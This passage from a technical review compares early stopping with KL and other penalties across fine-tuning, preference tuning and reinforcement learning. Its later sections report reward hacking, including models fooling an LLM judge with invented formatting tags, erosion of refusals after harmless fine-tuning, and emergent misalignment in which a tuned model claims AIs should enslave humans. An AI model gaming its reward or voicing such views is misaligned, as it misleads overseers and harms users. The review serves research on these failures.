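| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo, accuracy rose with the number of epochs even as validation loss rose substantially, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have lost much of the accuracy gain. The researchers had tuned the learning rate on the single-pass run, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the result.

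Since the number of updates was fixed, this table compares old and new examples and does not compare short and long runs. A second experiment allows that comparison. Olmo3-7B learned from mathematics solutions that Qwen3-8B had written, with either 6,400 or 25,600 updates:

| Examples | Accuracy after 6,400 updates | Accuracy after 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25.4% (8 epochs) | 30.1% (32 epochs) |
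| 1,600 | 22.1% (4 epochs) | 35.5% (16 epochs) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2 epochs) | 33.3% (8 epochs) |
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1 epoch) | 24.1% (4 epochs) |

The short run was undertrained on every dataset. Training longer helped least on the dataset of 800 examples, where the model had already seen each example eight times.

The models learned, in part, to finish their responses. After one epoch, they completed only 24% of responses before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished responses received no credit. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models learned a way of working from the examples more than facts. These benefits may not carry over to short answers, where ending a response is easy.

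Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model's most likely next token matches the training response at nearly every position. Olmo's gains leveled off around that point. Qwen3-4B performed best at 96.1% token accuracy and worse at 99.9%, so training until memorization is perfect can be too long. Some of this decline may instead come from the smaller dataset, since the training budget allowed only 400 examples at 128 epochs.

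*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, likewise recommends stopping SFT when the training loss and token accuracy flatten. In its example run, token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. A plateau in these metrics can indicate that the model has learned its examples, but it doesn't measure what the model lost during training.

### Stopping before the model memorizes text

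Memorizing training examples is harmful in itself if they contain private or copyrighted text. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They counted an example as memorized if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens from it, reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorization often rose sharply before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value, so stopping at either point came too late to prevent it.

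To detect memorization earlier, the researchers used a partial score, the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true continuation that also appear in the model's output, in any order. Examples that the model was about to memorize usually had much higher scores than those it never memorized. The researchers stopped training when the average score on the training set passed 20%.

They also tried a penalty that discourages the model from becoming much more confident in such sequences than the pretrained model was. This is a penalty on behavioral distance, limited to one kind of change, and it requires running the original model alongside the new one. A third method, Goldfish, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. Averaged over six models, the results were:

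| Method | Examples memorized | Shortfall from best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.4% | none |
| Stop on partial memorization | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Sequence penalty | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Goldfish | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Early stopping more than halved memorization, but the penalty did better on both memorization and performance. Choosing another epoch would probably not have let early stopping match the penalty, because an earlier stop should reduce memorization but hurt performance more, and a later one should do the opposite. Here, changing the training path gave a better tradeoff than stopping early, although one threshold and eight possible stopping points do not cover the full frontier.

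### Keeping answers varied for reinforcement learning

SFT often prepares a model for reinforcement learning, where the model must produce varied attempts because the training works by favoring the better ones. Common measures of variety are entropy and self-BLEU. Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ over the next-token probabilities, and in the three-candidate example it falls from 0.80 to 0.11 as the model becomes overconfident. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a model's responses share with one another, so a high value means little variety.

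Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that the best-scoring SFT checkpoint often did not lead to the best model after reinforcement learning. It had drifted too far from the base model's distribution, even before ordinary overfitting appeared. On mathematical reasoning, choosing the checkpoint with the most varied outputs gave consistently better final results. A modified loss, which adjusts training for individual tokens and subsequences, did better still. As with memorization, changing the updates helped more than choosing when to stop.

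In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) varied only the length of SFT on 5,000 programming problems, then trained each checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, averaged over three seeds. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

| SFT epochs | Entropy after SFT | Success on one attempt after SFT | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
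|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint that looked best after SFT turned out to be the worst starting point. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all succeed or all fail. If each of eight responses succeeds independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

which exceeds one half when $p$ is below 0.083. In one run, the success rate of the longest-trained checkpoint fell to 2% after 200 steps, where about 85% of groups would carry no signal. The formula explains why such a model gets stuck, but not why its success rate fell in the first place, since it had started with the highest one.

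The result depends on the model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B began with success rates of 35% to 41%, and its best pass@10 stayed between 86% and 89% regardless of how long SFT lasted. Even for Qwen, the gap was far smaller in a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, where the shortest- and longest-trained models scored 59.7% and 55.3% after GRPO. Both evaluations used only 40 problems.

Adding a KL penalty during GRPO did not rescue the longest-trained checkpoint, probably because SFT had already removed the variety. Developers have to preserve it during SFT. *Light-IF* (2025) does this without stopping early, by training on only a selected share of the tokens at each step.

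Validation loss is more useful for choosing a checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from than for judging single answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that held-out loss, and success over many attempts, predicted results after reinforcement learning much better than the SFT score did. The three-candidate example suggests why, since a confident mistake barely affects a single answer but raises the loss and makes further attempts nearly useless. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), validation loss fell to 0.684 and then rose slowly to about 0.71. Although this increase was small, the final checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point than an earlier one.

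### Choosing when to stop

The signals differ in what they protect, so no single one suits every run.

| Signal | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Well-judged probabilities and alternative answers | Better answers that differ from the references |
| Task score or human rating | Quality of the answers tested | Memorized text, lost variety |
| Training token accuracy | Against stopping too soon | All harm from continuing |
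| Partial memorization | Private or copyrighted text | Unfinished learning of the task |
| Entropy or self-BLEU | Variety for later reinforcement learning | Whether the varied answers are any good |

None of them directly measures forgetting of other skills. Kopiczko and colleagues tested general knowledge separately and found that many passes over 200 examples lowered scores less than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

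A short run helps when further training would harm the model faster than it improves it. This happens when the model memorizes text, when it trains on narrow customer tasks for more than two epochs, or when it still has to go through reinforcement learning. A short run can also limit the damage from a learning rate that is too high. In O'Neill and colleagues' one-epoch sweep, every LoRA run that finished well above its lowest validation loss had used the highest rate, 0.003.

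A run is undertrained if the model has not yet learned to do the task or complete its answers. The BERT models that guessed the most common label and the reasoning models that ran out of space are clear cases. The number of epochs and a rise in validation loss are not enough to identify an undertrained run. A developer can check by training a second model for longer, at the same or a lower learning rate and with its own schedule, and comparing the two models' answers.

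## Experiments with preference data and reward models

In preference tuning, the model has no reference responses to copy, and the main danger is that it learns to exploit errors in the judgments it trains on.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

A reward model is a network that assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually assume that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response that scores one point higher than another is then preferred 73% of the time. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$.

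Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned model, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at every token. The best possible model under this objective is

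$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In an idealized case, early stopping gives exactly the same models as a KL penalty. Suppose training has no penalty, can change the probability of every response separately, and follows the natural gradient, which measures step size by KL divergence. After time $t$, the model is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{t r}$, which is the penalized solution for $\beta=1/t$.

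For example, suppose a model gives a dull response with probability 0.50, a good one with probability 0.49 and a misleading one with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the misleading one a score of 2.

| Penalty β | Equivalent stopping time | KL from start | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
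| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.01 | 1.51 | −1.10 |

As training continues, the reward-model score keeps rising while the true reward rises and then collapses, which is called reward overoptimization or reward hacking. Here the penalty and the stopping time both select a point on the same path, so neither can give a better result than the other. Real training doesn't follow this path exactly.

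### The gold reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

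As the tuned model moved away from its start, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes and $b$ was smaller for larger proxies. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those on which the proxy had trained.

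The formula also shows how much of the gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. The gain peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, and at $c$ times that distance the model keeps a fraction $c\,(1-\log c)$ of the peak gain. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Stopping after half the ideal number of steps would therefore keep 85% of the peak gain, while training for twice the ideal number would keep only 61% and training for 2.7 times the ideal number would keep none.

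In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the KL penalty. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. It also made the gold score level off sooner, and the researchers compared its effect to early stopping.

Theory predicts the higher proxy score, since a penalized optimum has the highest proxy score possible at its KL. In these runs, the extra proxy score did not raise the gold score. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the difference in proxy score means the two methods produced different models. Those models might behave differently in ways that the gold score did not capture.

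Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. They varied the KL penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size. PPO also has an implicit penalty that keeps each update close to a recent version of the model, so the runs without a KL penalty were still somewhat constrained.

### Later tests of the penalty

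In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) combined early stopping with different penalties. They tuned Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and chose the stopping point by the win rate on training prompts. The table shows how often a judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, preferred the tuned models' responses over reference responses on test prompts.

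| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size even though all the runs used early stopping. This is evidence that the two are not equivalent in general, but it does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because the researchers did not compare win rates at equal KL. They also tried several strengths for each penalized method, which gave those methods an advantage in the search.

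The gradient penalty discourages large gradients and does not involve the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes its score a lot, and that training with small gradients avoids these peaks.

Another of their experiments does compare gold scores at equal KL. It trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. In the idealized case, two rounds of training at strength $\beta$ with a reset between them give $\pi_0 e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as one round at $\beta/2$, so resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. In the experiment, however, resets reached higher gold scores than any fixed penalty did at the same KL. The win rate was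 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty.

So the true reward depends on the path training takes as well as on the KL. The resets worked best when each round continued well after the reward had stopped rising, because the gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the model's responses only with this extra training. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, however, resets scored slightly lower than the fixed penalty (82.0% versus 82.5%).

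Other sources also disagree with the 2022 result or limit its scope. Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold score kept rising only close to the starting model, however strong the KL penalty was. A method that instead confined the model to responses resembling the reward model's training data avoided overoptimization at larger KL, so how far a model can safely move evidently depends on the direction.

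It also depends on the amount of preference data, but only weakly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 justifies only about 25% more steps, ignoring constants. This is an extrapolation from Aouad and colleagues, who selected or reweighted the starting model's responses and did not run reinforcement learning.

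### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the penalized optimum for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where

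$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the DPO loss can fail to penalize moving away from the starting model, even though that model appears in the loss. For example, if two responses each have probability 0.5 under the starting model and a single label favors one of them, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's probability approaches 1, for every value of $\beta$.

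The strength $\beta$ does affect how long the model takes to reach a given value of $h$. If small gradient steps act directly on $h$, the required step budget is $(e^{\beta h}+\beta h-1)/\beta^2$.

| Probability of preferred response | Budget, β = 0.1 | Budget, β = 1 | Budget, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47 | 10 | 82 |
| 99% | 104 | 103 | 108,000 |
| 99.9% | 169 | 1,005 | 111 million |

A large $\beta$ can slow the last part of training so much that no run completes it in practice, but training still never converges. The model stays near its starting point because the number of steps is limited.

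The penalty would still be effective if the data reflected the true preferences. When people prefer the first response 80% of the time, the average loss is lowest at $\beta h=\log 4$, which for $\beta=1$ gives that response a probability of 80%. But a single label is always unanimous, and even three independent labels would all agree 52% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is less affected because reward models underfit, so they never assign the infinite scores that unanimous labels imply. They mention early stopping as one remedy for DPO.

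Their own remedy, IPO, replaces the loss with

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

which has a finite minimum. In the example, the preferred response ends at 62% for $\beta=1$ and 99.3% for $\beta=0.1$. The coefficient again determines where training ends, although a small $\beta$ still allows an extreme result.

### Declines within the first epoch

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. The formula from the gold reward experiment also fitted these curves.

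With weak penalties, most of the largest models peaked within the first quarter of an epoch and got worse as KL kept rising. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated data did not cause the decline. Models trained with IPO moved less at the same $\beta$ and declined less, and at the largest size they hardly declined at all. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately.

Finding the peak requires judging actual responses. The training loss was not strongly related to the win rate. For a given model size, how accurately the tuned model's implied rewards ranked the pairs was not strongly related to the win rate either.

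### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even as both become less likely. Suppose a model starts with probability 0.4 for the preferred response, 0.4 for the rejected one and 0.2 for everything else. Training could move these to 0.79, 0.0079 and 0.2021, or to 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.9899. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, but the second model gives the preferred response only 1% of the time.

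In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Zayats and colleagues proved that the minima of the DPO loss include such cases when no response appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough. They also analyzed a model that treats a response as an unordered bag of words. Training this model moved probability toward responses that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The preferred response lost probability faster when the two responses were more similar.

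Some decline in the probability of the preferred responses is normal during DPO. Developers often train the starting model on these responses first, so they resemble its own outputs. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately minus the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, so it must become negative as the model moves away from its starting point. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate at first improved while the preferred responses became less likely, and worsened only after their probability had fallen further, so a falling probability is not enough reason to stop a run.

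### Newer penalties

Fisch and colleagues added an explicit forward KL penalty, $\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, to the DPO loss. In the one-pair example with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the probability of the preferred response then settles at 95.5%. They also trained the model to match the score differences of a separate reward model, which are always finite. On summarization data with an artificial link between length and preference, their methods did significantly better than DPO and IPO, especially when they combined the two changes. On unbiased data, the results were similar. They selected models during training using validation data, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from a badly chosen stopping time for DPO.

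*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced χPO, a variant of DPO that adds a chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y)-1$, to the KL penalty. This greatly increases the penalty for favoring responses that the starting model almost never gives. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 0.1 contributes about 1.15 to the KL but about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), χPO is provably robust to overoptimization, unlike standard DPO.

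*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes two other approaches. One adds an ordinary SFT term to DPO, which directly raises the probability of the preferred responses. The other, SimPO, removes the starting model from the loss, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far training moves the weights from their starting values.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that preference tuning with DPO or IPO lowered scores on common-sense and mathematics tests that the model had been trained for earlier. Adding an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model largely prevented these drops without lowering the score on a test related to the preference data.

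### Choosing the coefficient and the number of steps

When rewards have a limited range, the coefficient puts a ceiling on KL. A tuned model that does at least as well on the penalized objective as the starting model must satisfy

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\beta}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.1$, the average KL per response cannot exceed 10, however long training runs. Gao and colleagues saw KL level off under their stronger penalties. A step limit has to be set more precisely, because doubling the length of an unpenalized run roughly quadruples the KL.

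DPO has no such ceiling because its implicit rewards are unbounded. A step limit still works for DPO because it restricts how far the weights can move, whatever the labels are. It also restricts weight changes that affect only the model's responses to other kinds of prompts, which a KL penalty computed on the preference prompts would miss.

A step limit ends learning on every pair at once. Fisch and colleagues note that stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar responses may leave the model undertrained on more distinct pairs. The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, however, can vary between pairs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a higher $\beta$ where the preference label looks doubtful.

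### Reinforcement learning without a KL term

Many recent reasoning models are trained on problems whose answers a program can check, often without a KL penalty. On-policy training already tends to keep KL small, and a correct answer is harder to fake than a high reward-model score. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics and compared rewards from a program that checked the answers with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and graded the responses. The table gives true accuracy on test questions.

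| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty was useless or harmful, but when the judge scored them, the larger model improved with the penalty and collapsed without it. Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In the smaller model's run, true accuracy peaked early, so stopping there would have avoided much of the damage. However, the judge's score kept rising and would not have revealed the decline.

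Training runs need monitoring even when the reward is reliable. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Its training reward kept rising while its score on a 2024 mathematics competition peaked and then fell. The researchers then resumed training from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty toward it. Penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A strength of 1 prevented both the decline and any further improvement, so stopping at the checkpoint would have worked about as well.

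The penalty was a reverse KL, which is less sensitive than forward KL to answers that the model stops giving. Forward KL stayed high even when the penalty had made reverse KL small. Huang and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and instead added one correct solution from the earlier checkpoint to each group of new attempts. With this and a matching change to the training objective, the model kept improving past the point where the original run had begun to decline. The size of that decline is uncertain because the competition has only 30 questions and the researchers picked the checkpoint for its high score on them.

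## Experiments on losing safety training

Developers train a language model to be safe before they release it, and customers often fine-tune it further. In that case $w_0$ stands for the safety-trained weights, and the model may lose abilities such as refusing dangerous requests and giving harmless advice.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models for one epoch on popular instruction datasets meant for ordinary, useful tasks. They then sent the models harmful requests and counted how many responses GPT-4 judged highly harmful.

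| Model | Training data | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so one epoch in batches of 128 takes roughly 400 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the step budget is at most about 0.008. This keeps the weights close to $w_0$, but fine-tuning still weakened the refusals.

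Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. A smaller batch also means more steps per epoch, so the most aggressive combination had about 20 times the standard step budget. Training for more epochs also increases the budget, but it did not reliably make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitted models had become worse at answering harmful requests, in which case a lower harmfulness score would reflect lost competence rather than better safety.

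*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites another study in which harmfulness generally rose with the number of epochs. It also warns that researchers usually run such experiments only once and that different judges can rate the same response differently. The effect of the learning rate looks more consistent. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Dolly data damaged its safety less at lower learning rates. At a rate of 0.00001, the model complied with 13.9% of harmful requests, far less than at higher rates, even after training on the examples the researchers ranked as riskiest.

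Refusals may also fail suddenly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites studies in which models stayed stable for several steps and then failed quickly. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 99.9% (log-odds of 6.9), and training lowers the log-odds by the same amount at each step. When the log-odds have fallen halfway to zero, the model still refuses 97% of the time. At zero it refuses half the time, and after half as many more steps, only 3% of the time. Stopping at the halfway point would prevent most of the harm, but a developer who watched only the refusal rate would have little warning. Measuring the probability of refusing directly would show the decline sooner.

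### Emergent misalignment

Narrowly bad training data can also make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, for example asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

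The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for teaching, for instance. The researchers therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not only their content.

Emergent misalignment is distinct from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A base model with no safety training also became misaligned after training on insecure code, but not on secure code, so forgetting safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

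To see when the misalignment appears, Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps of fine-tuning. Before step 40, models trained on secure and insecure code had already begun to differ in the kind of code they wrote, but their misalignment began to differ only after about step 40. Performance on the coding task kept improving after that point, so the researchers doubted that early stopping would be a simple remedy.

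### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested early stopping as a remedy. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, for about 40 steps using LoRA. They then compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others became misaligned with one. For each of these seven runs, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code version was not significantly more misaligned than the secure-code version.

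| Model | Share of task learned at the latest safe step | Latest safe step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (two runs) | 75.1% and 96.6% | 12 and 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (two runs) | 93.3% and 100% | 8 in both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100% | 32 |

In five of the seven runs, stopping in time kept at least 90% of the new skill. However, the researchers chose each checkpoint using the misalignment test itself, so this was close to oracle early stopping. The safe stopping step ranged from 8 to 36 and differed by a factor of two between the two runs of Qwen3-235B, so a developer could not copy a step limit from one run to another. A statistically insignificant difference also does not prove safety. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

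Early stopping failed when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. The test was somewhat unfair to early stopping because it included questions about harm and safety, so part of the measured misalignment was the task itself. A separate tendency to repeat common falsehoods was easier to avoid. In four of the six cases analyzed after medical training, at least one checkpoint avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

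OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, and the misalignment fell by 76.5%. Because the number of steps stayed the same, the lower rate cut the step budget (learning rate times number of steps) by 97%, which suggests that the default budget was far larger than the task required.

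Results with other schedules are less encouraging. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. None produced a clearly safer model at the same or a lower loss. The schedules seem to have reached different points on the same tradeoff between loss and safety, as early stopping would.

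Staying close to $w_0$ may even favor the wrong solution. Soligo and colleagues found that learning to be misaligned in general takes a smaller change in the weights than learning to misbehave only in the narrow domain. Among models that have fully learned such a task, a plain L2-SP penalty would then be smaller for the broadly misaligned one. Early stopping can help only if the model becomes good enough at the task before fully learning it.

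*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect features of the datasets and tests. Its recommendations include controlling for response length.

### Penalties toward the safe model

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defenses on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the new training data. Another was LDIFS, the penalty on feature changes that had worked well for CLIP. Others added 5% of ordinary, harmless instruction data, chosen either at random or because misaligned models predicted it much worse than the safe model did. The task score in the table is the share of answers that showed the narrow bad behavior the new training data was meant to teach.

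| Defense | Code: broad misalignment | Code: task | Medical: broad misalignment | Medical: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| LDIFS | 3.6% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Random safe data | 0.6% | 51.7% | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected safe data | 0.3% | 52.8% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

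For insecure code, a weak KL penalty removed most of the misalignment while barely affecting the task. For medical advice, only a penalty strong enough to block nearly a third of the task learning had that effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the same contrast with early stopping, although they used different models. Selected safe data changed what the model learned in a way that the KL penalty did not, reducing misalignment in both domains without affecting the task.

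Each figure comes from a single run, and Kaczér and colleagues did not compare the KL penalty with early stopping or a lower learning rate, so the results do not show that it is better than either. The failure of LDIFS is also inconclusive. Raising its strength from 0.01 to 1 hardly changed misalignment or task performance, so it was probably too weak to influence training.

The KL penalty sometimes blocked legitimate learning, most of all when the new task contradicted something the model had already learned. In one harmless task, arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task, but with a penalty strength of 0.1 the model scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training. On questions in Faroese, which the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty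 and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a strength of 0.1, but its accuracy fell to 61.3% with a strength of 1.

A narrower penalty can avoid some of this cost. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a safe Llama model with a misaligned version of it and identified 20 internal features that could turn the misalignment on or off. During fine-tuning they added the penalty

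$$\lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\; s_k\,(z_k(w)-z_k(w_0))\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if an increase is harmful and −1 if a decrease is. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, it reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%, a better tradeoff than they obtained with a KL penalty.

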